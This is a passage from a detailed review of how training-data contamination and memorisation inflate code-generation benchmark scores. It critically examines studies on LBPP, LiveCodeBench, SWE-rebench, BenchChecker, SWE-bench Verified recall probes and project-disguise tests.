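Riddell and colleagues found that removing seen problems lowered every model's score but left the ranking unchanged. But in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) wrote a new benchmark of 161 Python problems, LBPP, and found that 28 models ranked differently on it than on HumanEval. Mistral Large fell from first to fifth, Claude 3 Haiku fell from eighth to fourteenth, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first.

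The two studies made different comparisons. Riddell and colleagues removed problems from an existing benchmark and compared only three families of models. The ranking was unlikely to change because one family was far ahead and the other two had both trained on the Pile, so removing problems with answers in the Pile lowered both their scores.

Matton and colleagues replaced the benchmark with a harder one, whose writers had to produce problems that a strong in-house model could not solve. Models can differ in how well they handle hard problems, so their ranks could change even if none of them had seen any answers. Chance could also change the ranks, because a score near 50% on 161 problems has a standard error of about four percentage points, and only five points separated third place from sixth on LBPP. The changes in rank are therefore weak evidence of contamination.

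Matton and colleagues have stronger evidence on how answers spread. They searched GitHub by keyword and found every HumanEval prompt at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Answers can also reach a model through synthetic data, which are training examples written by another model. When they added a popular synthetic dataset called evol-instruct to one model's fine-tuning data, its HumanEval score rose by 9%, its MBPP score rose by 2%, and its LBPP score stayed the same. Many of the synthetic prompts closely resemble HumanEval's, so the gain could come from leaked answers or from practice on the same narrow type of problem. Searching only for exact copies of the benchmark would not reveal either one.

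### Success before and after GPT-4's training cutoff

GPT-4's training data are secret, so outsiders had to use problems' publication dates to judge which ones the model might have seen. In March 2023, Horace He reported that it had solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones.

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) studied this observation systematically in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the models' September 2021 cutoff and 1,378 from after it. For each problem, they counted how often its name or number appeared in public GitHub repositories. They estimated how well this count predicted the share of test cases a model's program passed, controlling for the problem's difficulty.

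| Model | Odds ratio before the cutoff | Odds ratio after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.045 (1.039–1.051) | 1.000 (0.986–1.014) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.025 (1.019–1.031) | 1.014 (0.998–1.030) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. Before the cutoff, each step up on a logarithmic scale of GitHub mentions raised GPT-4's odds of passing a test by 4.5%. After the cutoff, GitHub mentions made no difference. This is better evidence than a fall in scores alone, because harder problems after 2021 would lower scores but wouldn't explain why popularity stopped predicting success. The result for GPT-3.5 Turbo is less clear because its two intervals overlap.

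The effect is small, however: an odds ratio of 1.045 would raise a 50% chance of passing to 51.1%. Popular problems may also have more tutorials that explain the technique, which would help a model generalize without storing the answer. And if GPT-4 had memorized whole problem pages from seeing many copies, it should have been better at recalling the titles of popular problems, but Roberts and colleagues found no link between popularity and title recall.

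They also used Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people normally solve by writing a program. They asked the models for only the final number, not code. On problems from before the cutoff, GPT-4's odds of success rose by 47.8% with each step up in GitHub mentions. Neither model solved any of the 72 later problems in the analysis, so the later data can't show whether popularity still mattered. But producing the right number for old puzzles and never for new ones looks a lot like recall of the answers. The test is weak evidence of how GPT-4 wrote programs, and both models have since been superseded.

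### LiveCodeBench and the trouble with a drop in scores

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) builds the date split into the benchmark. It collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and labels each with its contest date, so testers can limit the evaluation of a new model to problems published after the model's training cutoff. The paper covers 511 problems published between May 2023 and May 2024.

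One DeepSeek model scored much lower on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, just before the model's release. GPT-4o scored lower on those published after October 2023, its training cutoff. Jain and colleagues concluded that both models had probably trained on the older problems. The drop appeared mainly on LeetCode, while scores on AtCoder stayed fairly stable.

Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that a drop of this kind can also occur without any leak. They scored five models on forecasting questions about events whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the answers could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. A model's knowledge of the world is most current near its cutoff and becomes outdated after that. They also proved that scores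 and dates alone can't separate this effect from leaked answers, no matter how many questions one adds.

Their remedy is to compare the model with others that have no cutoff near the same date:

$$\text{jump} = (\text{before} - \text{after})_{\text{tested model}} - (\text{before} - \text{after})_{\text{comparison models}}$$

Here "before" and "after" are average scores on problems from the 160 days on either side of the tested model's cutoff. If later contests are harder, every model's score falls and the difference in difficulty cancels out. Zhang and Stadie applied this method to LiveCodeBench problems up to April 2025, using comparison models whose cutoffs came after those problems.

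| Model | Training cutoff | Jump at the cutoff (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 9.0 | Above zero |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 9.5 | Above zero |
| GPT-5 Mini | May 2024 | 0.5 | −5.8 to 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | July 2024 | 5.1 | −1.3 to 11.5 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | −11.9 | −18.5 to −5.1 |
| Kimi K2 | December 2024 | −0.2 | −7.8 to 7.5 |

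Scores for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since superseded, change abruptly at each model's own training cutoff, with no significant jump at any of the other dates tested. Rising problem difficulty is a poor explanation for this pattern, so exposure to older problems in training probably raised the models' scores on them.

The newer models show no clear sign of a leak, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a jump of several points. GPT-5's figure is negative because the comparison models did relatively better on the later problems, which a benefit from leaked answers can't explain. The assumption that difficulty affects all models equally therefore failed. The method also measures only the effect near the cutoff, where solutions have had little time to spread. The effect could be larger for older problems whose solutions have been copied many more times.

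### SWE-rebench and fresh bug reports

Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, applied the date split to repairs of real software. Their automated system builds tasks much as SWE-bench does, but uses a language model to work out how to install each project. It produced 21,336 Python tasks from 3,468 repositories. They chose 294 tasks for the benchmark and ran each model five times with the same simple agent program.

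| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Tasks from January 2025 | Tasks from March–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | not reported | 31.1% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | 39.7% | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024 version) | 35.2% | 19.1% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 8.2% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 8.2% | 9.3% |

Every model with a score on SWE-bench Verified did worse on the fresh tasks in SWE-rebench, and Badertdinov and colleagues suggest that contamination may have inflated some of the older scores. But the benchmarks also differ in quality, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from recall. Software developers screened SWE-bench Verified to remove unfair tasks, while SWE-rebench relied on automatic checks, and Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some SWE-rebench tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone.

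Scores also vary a lot between batches. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first in the February 2026 batch of 57 tasks with 65.3%, according to AI-Radar's news report *SWE-rebench*. The same model had solved 51.7% of 48 tasks a month earlier, AI-Radar reported. The open model GLM-5 rose from 42.1% to 62.8%. The models had not changed, but the February tasks may have been easier, and the organizers had removed a limit of 80 steps per task.

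AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* notes that the six best models on SWE-bench Verified were within 1.3 points of each other, while the gap on SWE-rebench was nearly six points, and treats this as a sign of contamination. But six points on SWE-rebench's 57 tasks is between three and four tasks, so chance could easily produce the wider gap. Later batches should be more informative, and the next one had 110 tasks from March to May 2026, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*.

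### How BenchChecker looks for contaminated fixes

Fresh tasks avoid contamination, but they don't show how much it affected an older benchmark. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) try to sort the tasks of existing bug-fixing benchmarks into contaminated and clean ones, even for closed models that return only text. Developers usually train models on recent copies of repositories, which still contain a fix adopted years ago if the project never removed it. Wu, He and colleagues therefore count a task as contaminated if the repository was in the training data and still contained the fix at the training cutoff.

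The repository test checks the first condition by asking the model to complete snippets of the project's code. The researchers choose snippets that recur within the repository, because a model trained on it is likely to have memorized them. Each snippet ends in a word that few other repositories contain and that a small language model can't easily guess from the preceding text. The model scores a hit if any of its many responses contains this missing last word.

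A model can also guess some of these words without having seen the repository. Wu and colleagues estimate the chance of a lucky hit, $P_0$, at about 0.08 for Python and 0.2 for the more repetitive Java. If $k$ of $n$ snippets are hits, the probability of doing at least that well by luck is

$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} P_0^{\,i} (1-P_0)^{n-i}$$

For example, five hits on 20 Python snippets would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. In practice, the researchers give more weight to hits on rarer or harder-to-guess words.

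The patch test checks the second condition and doesn't involve the model. It removes comments and formatting from the human fix, finds the matching function in the project's code as it stood at the cutoff, and measures how similar the two are. If the result is unclear, it puts the later code into the old, buggy version of the project and runs the benchmark's tests. A pass means the repository still contained an equivalent fix.

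Wu and colleagues tested the method on three open models, using The Stack v2 to determine which fixes each model had seen. Their main measure, AUC, is the probability that the method ranks a random contaminated task above a random clean one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The method scored around 0.9 across six benchmarks, while four existing methods, which use the probabilities a model assigns to text, scored around 0.5. For StarCoder2 on SWE-bench Verified, the method flagged 97.9% of the contaminated tasks and 9.0% of the clean ones.

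The StarCoder2 results are the most trustworthy of the three. Wu and colleagues also treat the original StarCoder as trained on The Stack v2, but Riddell and colleagues say its base model was trained on the earlier Stack.

### Leaderboard scores after filtering

Wu and colleagues then applied BenchChecker to public leaderboard submissions as of October 2025. They recalculated each score using only the clean tasks and reported the relative fall, so a drop from 50% to 40% counts as a 20% fall.

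- **SWE-bench Verified:** the ten best submissions lost between 5.2% and 11.8% of their original scores.
- **Multi-SWE-bench (Java tasks):** the ten best lost between 9.9% and 55.9%.
- **Medium-difficulty tasks:** on SWE-bench Verified tasks that would take a person one to four hours, the ten best lost 20% or more. The loss on medium tasks in Multi-SWE-bench averaged about 40%.

The largest percentage losses are based on very few tasks. The 55.9% loss comes from a Llama 4 submission that solved 20 of 128 Java tasks and 4 of the 58 clean ones. If two more of its 20 successes had been on clean tasks, the loss would have been about 34%. On SWE-bench Verified, only 21 to 25 of the medium-difficulty tasks were clean. A typical Claude 4 submission solved 14 of all 42 medium-difficulty tasks and 6 of 25 clean ones, a loss of 28%. If two more of its 14 successes had been on clean tasks, the loss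 would have been 4%.

Part of the overall loss also comes from the mix of tasks. Medium-difficulty tasks make up 8% of SWE-bench Verified but 14% of the clean set for Claude 4. The submission with the 11.8% loss fell from 70.4% to 62.1%. If it had kept its original success rate at each level of difficulty, it would still have fallen to 67.3% on the clean set. So the harder mix explains about three of the eight points lost, and contamination can explain at most five.

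A more basic problem is that a "clean" task is usually one whose fix developers had since removed or rewritten, not one too new for the model to have seen. The repository test flagged every benchmark repository as present in every closed model's training data, so the patch test alone decided which tasks were clean. Most of the fixes are from before 2023, and nearly all of the models have cutoffs in 2024 or later. The removal and rewriting of fixes also explains why Claude 4 had more clean tasks (174) than GPT-4 (132) despite its later cutoff.

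Developers may be more likely to rewrite complicated code, which would make the clean tasks harder for reasons unrelated to recall. The original pull requests also stay on GitHub after the code has changed, so a model trained on pull requests could have seen the fix for a "clean" task. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that training on full project histories would defeat the patch test. They suggest excluding every task from any repository that the first test flags, but that would leave no SWE-bench Verified tasks for closed models.

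### Whether newer models lose less

The loss on SWE-bench Verified shrank from about 40% for a 2023 model to about 5% for a 2025 model. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that newer models generalize better. The 2023 figure comes from GPT-4 alone, and the 5% is the lowest of the 2025 losses, which ranged from 5.2% to 14.7%. The table also gives the losses in percentage points, calculated from Wu and colleagues' counts.

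| Model (release) | All 500 tasks | Clean tasks | Relative loss | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 22.4% | 12.9% | 42.5% | 9.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 47.2% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 13.9 |
| Claude 3.7 (February 2025) | 63.2% | 53.9% | 14.7% | 9.3 |
| Doubao-Seed (May 2025) | 78.8% | 74.7% | 5.2% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 71.8% | 64.4% | 10.3% | 7.4 |

The trend is much weaker when measured in points. Claude 3.7 lost about as many points as GPT-4, but from a score nearly three times as high. Much of the fall in relative loss therefore comes from newer models solving more tasks of both kinds. This could mean that newer models generalize better, or that they trained on more pull requests and so had seen fixes for the clean tasks too.

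Contamination alone doesn't determine whether a model solves a task. All ten of the best submissions failed on 30 contaminated tasks, most often because they edited the wrong part of the code. A model that has memorized a fix still has to work out where it belongs. All ten solved 61 of the clean tasks, but the bug reports for 21 of these contained hints about the solution.

Scores have since risen so high that this kind of filtering can reveal little about the best models. On September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led SWE-bench Verified with 97.0%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). That leaves 15 tasks unsolved. Even if all 15 were among 174 clean tasks, the model would still solve 91.4% of the clean set, a relative drop of less than 6%.

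## Tests of whether models remember SWE-bench answers

BenchChecker estimates which fixes were available to a model during training, but the model may have memorized few of them. To test recall, researchers have prompted models for parts of SWE-bench answers without providing the code needed to work them out.

### Naming the buggy file from the bug report alone

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all since replaced by newer ones. Given only a project's name and the text of an issue, each model had to name the file that needed changing. An answer was correct if it exactly matched the path of any file edited by the gold patch. On SWE-bench Verified, accuracy ranged from 60% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 76% for OpenAI's o3.

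A model can also name the right file without remembering the fix. In one task, a user complains that scikit-learn's `RidgeClassifierCV` rejects the option `store_cv_values`, and the example code imports `linear_model` from the library. Anyone who knows how scikit-learn arranges its files could make a good guess. Liang and colleagues therefore also scored the models on just the 73% of SWE-bench Verified issues that contained no file paths or import statements. o3 still named the right file for 70% of these.

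That filter doesn't remove the advantage of knowing a project well, so they ran the same test on five other sets of tasks. The averages below are calculated from the scores in their charts.

| Tasks | Number | o3 | Average of ten models | Average without path or import clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 67% | 59% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 69% | 64% | 57% |
| Recent issues from the same projects | 217 | 59% | 50% | 39% |
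| Issues from seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 55% | 50% | 37% |
| Refactoring tasks (RefactorBench) | 39 | 43% | 34% | 33% |
| C# issues | 75 | 30% | 25% | 12% |

The paper's text and charts give different scores for two of these sets. The best score on outside projects is 53% in the text but 56% in the charts, and the range for recent issues is 50–68% in the text but 43–59% in the charts.

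The last two rows are poor comparisons. The refactoring instructions average 15 tokens, compared with 451 for a SWE-bench Verified issue, so they give a model much less information. The C# set differs in programming language as well as in projects.

### Memory of a task or familiarity with a project

The recent issues are the most useful comparison because they come from the same projects as SWE-bench. A model that simply knew those projects well should do about equally well on old and recent issues, but all ten models did 14 to 22 percentage points worse on the recent ones.

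Liang and colleagues conclude that the models remember specific benchmark tasks and are also biased toward the 12 projects in SWE-bench. Their data support the first conclusion better than the second. A bias toward those projects should have made the models do better on recent issues from them than on issues from other popular projects, but the average was about 50% for both.

The gap between old and recent issues could have other causes. Recent bugs may be harder to locate, perhaps because a mature project has already fixed its simpler ones, or because developers have moved files since the model's training. Liang and colleagues compared project size and issue length for three of the sets, but not for the recent issues. Most of the recent issues came after SWE-bench's collection date, but not necessarily after each model's training cutoff. Some models may therefore have seen some of the fixes,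 which would make the gap smaller than the full effect of recall.

The models also did about three points better on SWE-bench Verified than on other SWE-bench tasks. Liang and colleagues read this as a sign of extra exposure to the popular subset, but human reviewers chose the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which could easily account for such a small difference.

### Rebuilding deleted functions

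Liang and colleagues also tested recall of the code itself. They took the files that a gold patch edits, deleted every function the patch changes, and gave a model the remaining code, the issue, and the names of the missing functions. The model had to write the functions as they should read after the fix. The score is the share of five-token sequences in the model's version that also appear in the real one.

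| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Recent issues, same projects | Other popular projects | C# issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 34.9% | 18.2% | 13.9% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.0% | 9.8% | 7.4% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 13.9% | 8.0% | 7.1% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3% | 6.1% | 6.0% | 11.5% |
| o3-mini | 3.6% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 9.8% |

All eight models in this test scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than on recent issues from the same projects. The difference was large for Claude 4 Opus but only about two points for GPT-4.1, whose output overlapped more with the C# functions than with the SWE-bench ones.

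High overlap here is evidence that a model remembers the function, but not necessarily the fix, because most of a fixed function is usually code that predates the bug report. To test for recall of the fix itself, Liang and colleagues measured whether each output was closer to the fixed version or the buggy one. On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude models' outputs were about 3 to 6 points closer to the fixed version. On recent issues, most models' outputs were closer to the buggy version. This is consistent with models recalling the older fixes, but the models had also read the issue and been told to resolve it, so the output of a model that worked out the fix would also be closer to the fixed version.

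In a third test, models saw only the code just before each edit and had to continue it. A task counted as recalled if the model reproduced at least one edited block exactly. The rate ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. This test had no comparison set, and an edited block can be a single predictable line. o3-mini's result suggests that many blocks were easy to guess, since its output had almost no overlap with the deleted functions.

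### OpenAI's probe of three models

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that models had seen some of the answers in training and that many of the tasks they still failed had unfair tests.

To look for remembered answers, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every task:

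1. GPT-5 received the task's ID, its description, the gold patch and the tests.
2. It questioned the other model for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. It could also write the opening words of the other model's reply.
3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had come out, from "none" to "strong".
4. In the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the examples they published.

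The clearest example is a task from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Given only the ID `django__django-11099`, Gemini 3 Flash replied that Django's username check accepts a line break at the end of a name. It also gave the right file and line numbers and wrote out the fix, which replaces `$` with `\Z` at the end of two search patterns. The ID doesn't describe the bug, so Gemini must have recalled these details.

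In another example, GPT-5.2 received part of a bug description and recalled two lines that end a login attempt early if the username or password is missing. The real fix puts these lines after the code that looks for a username under another name, such as an email address. GPT-5.2 put them before that code, which could reject valid logins, so its answer is not the exact gold patch, though OpenAI describes it that way.

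OpenAI found at least some recall in all three models, but it published examples without an overall rate. It also did not report a run on tasks too new for the models to have seen, which would show how often a questioner who knows the answer can steer a model toward it. The closest thing to a control is SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark on which the same procedure found fewer and weaker cases and no complete gold patch.

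### How flawed tests reward remembered details

OpenAI also audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of about 82 tasks (59.4%). That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that o3 struggled with, but the 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark.

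In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, the tests for one fix to Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix that gives the function a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior missing from the task description. One change to SymPy, a mathematics library, resolved three issues. The tests cover all three, but the description includes only one.

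A model that remembers the original change can supply details missing from the issue, as with the scikit-learn task whose test required an exact warning. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. One of them, another Django task, needs a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the comment that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". It was added in Django 4.1, which was still in development at the point where the task is set.

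This is better evidence than any of the recovered patches that recall affected a score, because the model used the remembered detail while solving the task. But the model may have learned that detail from somewhere other than the patch. Django's release notes describe the parameter, and a programmer who had used the later version would know it too.

If all 31 of those successes depended on remembered details, recall added 6.2 percentage points to GPT-5.2's score. Some may have been good guesses, since a model can sometimes pick the name that a project's developers would choose. The figure also excludes any help recall gave on tasks with fair tests.

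Claude Opus 5 later failed only 15 SWE-bench Verified tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered flawed. Either the model knew details that the issues don't contain, or those details were easier to guess than the reviewers thought.

### Revealing the bug report piece by piece

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the overall rates that OpenAI's post lacks. Its recall test was background to a study of rewritten repositories. Human experts split each SWE-bench Verified issue into small pieces of information and ordered them from general to specific. A model first saw only the task ID and a few pieces, with no access to the code, the gold patch or the tests. After each round, the experts checked whether the model had produced anything specific to the task that wasn't already in the prompt, then either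 revealed more of the issue or asked for more detail.

They sorted the results into four levels: no recall, recall of the affected files or symbols (names in the code), recall of the repair's logic, and recall of the patch or tests. Every model they tested showed some recall on more than 65% of tasks and recalled the patch or tests on more than 18%.

The 65% figure probably includes a lot of informed guessing. Naming an affected file is enough to count, and Liang and colleagues found that models named the right file for about half of the issues from projects outside the benchmark. The 18% figure is stronger evidence of memory, but some fixes are so short that a model could predict them once it understands the bug. Running the same probe on unseen tasks would show how many apparent memories are guesses, but Chen and colleagues don't describe doing this.

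### From recalling a fix to solving a task

Even if a model can recite a fix, it may still have worked out that fix when it solved the task. For closed models, outsiders have no comparison model that could show whether it did.

The share of patches a model can recite isn't enough to determine how much recall raised its score. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 tasks, including all 90 (18%) whose patches it can recite. It solves 310 of the other 410, or 76%. If it would have solved the 90 at the same rate without remembering the patches, it would have solved about 68 of them, so recall added about 22 tasks, or 4.4 percentage points. Recall added nothing if the model would have solved all 90 anyway, and 18 points if it would have solved none.

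The published examples have the same problem. Gemini's recitation of the username task includes a bug report that contains the corrected search pattern, so in a normal test the prompt may give away the answer. This could be common. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) cites an earlier manual check in which about a third of successful patches had their solution in the issue text or comments.

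Song had Claude Opus 4.6 try to solve SWE-bench Verified tasks rather than recite them. The model attempted nine tasks five times each, in separate sessions, given only the issue text. The nine included the three tasks in OpenAI's published examples.

- **The two Django tasks:** Claude wrote the same patch all five times, without any analysis first. For the login bug it matched the gold patch, and for the username bug it came close. In separate runs with the project's code, its patches passed every time.
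- **The third task, from the astronomy library Astropy:** Claude wrote five different patches, none of them close to the gold patch. In the separate runs, all five attempts failed the tests.

The Astropy result is striking because Claude Opus 4.5, the previous version, had quoted four lines of the relevant code, and the comment above them, to OpenAI's questioner. But the gold patch deletes those lines. Anyone working on the task can read them in the repository, and remembering them word for word doesn't give a model the fix.

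Song takes identical patches as a sign of recall, which is reasonable for long patches. But these two fixes are tiny, and Song used a setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as possible, so a model could easily reach the same short fix five times by reasoning. On another Astropy task, Claude wrote nearly the same patch every time, but it was not the gold patch and did not pass.

### Comparing passing patches with the reference

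Another way to look for recall is to compare the patches agents write during normal tests with the human ones. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, did this for a new benchmark from Scale AI. Its refactoring tasks, which ask an agent to reorganize code without changing what it does, come from real changes in public projects, but experts wrote new descriptions for them. For each passing patch, the researchers calculated the Jaccard similarity between its added lines and those of the human patch.

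The average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On separate tasks that ask agents to write tests, the average was 0.08 to 0.11 for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the agents wrote their solutions independently, though they acknowledge that this doesn't rule out memorization.

The refactoring patches have more in common than the researchers' description suggests. They say that the agents shared a third to a half of their added lines with the human patch, but Jaccard similarity is a share of both patches' lines combined. For two patches of equal length with similarity $J$, the share of lines in common is

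$$\frac{2J}{1+J}$$

That comes to about 68% for Claude and 52% for GPT-5.4. These figures are weak evidence of recall, because refactoring often means moving existing code, and two people who move the same function will add the same lines.

The result also provides little evidence about SWE-bench Verified, where the human patches are about one-thirtieth as long. A model is much more likely to reproduce a three-line fix exactly than a hundred-line change, whether by recall or by reasoning.

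Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHBENCH*, found many more close matches in fixes for security flaws. They used SEC-bench, a set of 300 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, and scored each generated patch against the developers' own:

$$\mathrm{DiffBLEU} = 0.3\,B + 0.3\,B_w + 0.2\,M_{\mathrm{syntax}} + 0.2\,M_{\mathrm{data}}$$

Here $B$ is the BLEU score of the two patches, and $B_w$ is a version that gives more weight to the language's keywords. The other two terms measure how well the surrounding code matches in structure and data flow. A patch counted as memorized if it scored above 0.75.

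They tested each model alone, with the vulnerable code in the prompt, and as an agent that could explore the project and run it. They also tested the agents on their own benchmark, PatchBench, which they built by moving old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the projects and rewriting the surrounding code.

| Model | Alone, SEC-bench | As an agent, SEC-bench | As an agent, PatchBench |
|---|---|---|---|
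| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% | 0.9% |

Shen and colleagues suggest that agents recall more because they see more of the original code, which prompts their memory. But agents can also test their fixes, so they may instead be finding the right fix more often. Many memory bugs have one natural fix, such as checking that an index is within bounds, and two good programmers would write it much the same way.

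The score can't separate these explanations. To choose the threshold, three security researchers judged whether pairs of patches were similar, not whether a model had memorized anything. The score also excludes comments and error message text, which are some of the best clues to copying because their wording is arbitrary. In Shen and colleagues' example, the agent added the same check as the developer in the same place, but with a different error message and a new comment.

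The fall to almost zero on PatchBench suggests that the earlier matches came from recall, but harder bugs may also explain part of it. PatchBench includes only bugs whose fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, which makes the right place to edit harder to find. About 40% of the agents' patches scored zero because they edited a completely different part of the code. Rewriting the SEC-bench tasks without selecting harder ones would show how much of the fall comes from removing familiar code.

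### Excluding tasks that show signs of memorization

Some developers now screen for recall when they report their own scores. Raghavendra and colleagues note that, for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic checked three versions of SWE-bench and left tasks that showed signs of memorization out of its headline results.

*Benchmark Contamination*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's abilities and risks), describes how the screening works. A Claude model compares each generated patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability that the model under test had memorized it. It raises the estimate for code that matches word for word and comments with the same distinctive wording, but disregards similarities that any competent programmer would produce. This makes the screening better suited to detecting recall than a plain similarity score,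 though it relies on a model's judgment of what a competent programmer would write.

Anthropic then recalculated the scores with stricter and looser limits on that probability. Pass rates stayed stable and Mythos Preview came first at every limit, according to *Section 6*, another page of the same summary. This is good evidence that word-for-word recall doesn't explain Mythos Preview's lead over the other models.

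A small drop in score after removing flagged tasks is weak evidence that recall contributes little to the score. Suppose a model solves 450 of 500 tasks and the auditor flags 100 of its successful patches, more than a fifth of them. Removing those tasks leaves 350 solved out of 400, so the score falls only from 90% to 87.5%.

The screening can also miss recall that is barely visible in the text. An agent could write an otherwise original patch for the Django task and pass only because it remembered the name `edit_only`.

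## Tests that change the surface of a task or the programming language

Recall can help a model pass a test even when nothing in its answer shows it, so some researchers change the task instead of inspecting the output. If only the wording, the names in the code or the programming language changes, a model that generalizes should do about as well as before. A model that depends on a memorized answer may fail to recognize the task, or may return code that doesn't fit the changed version.

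This reasoning holds only if the changed task is no harder than the original, because otherwise a generalizing model will lose points too. The change must also be big enough that a stored answer no longer helps, which is why audits based on paraphrased questions can miss contamination.

Tests of this kind date from 2023. Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave models Python programs that began by swapping the names of two built-in functions, such as `len` and `print`. The models mostly kept using the names in the usual way, and some larger models were more confident in the mistake. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to work in an imaginary version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero, and it did much worse than in ordinary Python. Those models are long out of date, and both tests required suppressing a habit, which human programmers also find hard.

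### Disguising a whole project

Chen and colleagues, whose recall probe found signs of memory on most SWE-bench Verified tasks, also built SchrodingerRepo, a system that disguises a project before an agent sees it. It makes four kinds of change:

- **Issue wording:** One language model rewrites the bug report, and another checks that nothing essential is missing.
- **Names:** The project's own files, classes and functions get new names. For example, `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, with `Query` becoming `Ledger` everywhere else too. Names from Python itself and from outside libraries stay the same.
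- **Order:** Functions and classes move to new positions within their files.
- **Code near the fix:** A model rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same, bug included.

The renaming changes only what the agent sees. Software translates everything the agent reads into the new names and translates its commands back before running them. Chen and colleagues kept a reordered or rewritten version of the code only if the project tests that had passed still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. They limited reordering and rewriting to the files or code that the gold patch touches, and they ran each model on three different disguised versions of every task.

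| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Issue wording | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Names | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Order | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Code near the fix | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

The full disguise lowered these models' scores by 6.0 to 11.2 percentage points. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell 14.4 points, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leaked answers, so its loss isn't comparable with the others. All four models are well behind the current leaders, which solve nearly all of SWE-bench Verified.

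Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. For DeepSeek, renaming alone lowered the score as much as all four changes together. Rewriting the code near the fix lowered scores by only 1.2 to 2.8 points, although a model that relied on a stored patch should have struggled when the code to be patched looked different. This suggests that the models relied less on stored fixes than on familiarity with the project. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that remembers the idea of a fix can adapt it to rewritten code.

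The agents also needed more actions per task. DeepSeek's average rose from 46 to 100, and GPT-5.4-mini's rose from 11 to 20. For both, more than 80% of the extra actions were exploration, such as listing folders, searching, reading files and running small experiments. Exploration may make up much of a normal run too, so the increase in total actions is more informative than the share of the extra actions spent exploring.

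In one Django task, Django overwrites a `get_FOO_display()` method that a programmer has defined. In the original project, the agent searched for `get_.*_display` in the right folder almost immediately and finished in 37 actions. It needed 217 actions to produce the same patch in the disguised project.

The effect was less consistent when the models only had to answer questions about code. On 144 questions about three other projects, the full disguise lowered GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 70.4 to 65.7 out of 100, but DeepSeek's only from 73.0 to 72.4.

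### Whether the disguise makes the tasks harder

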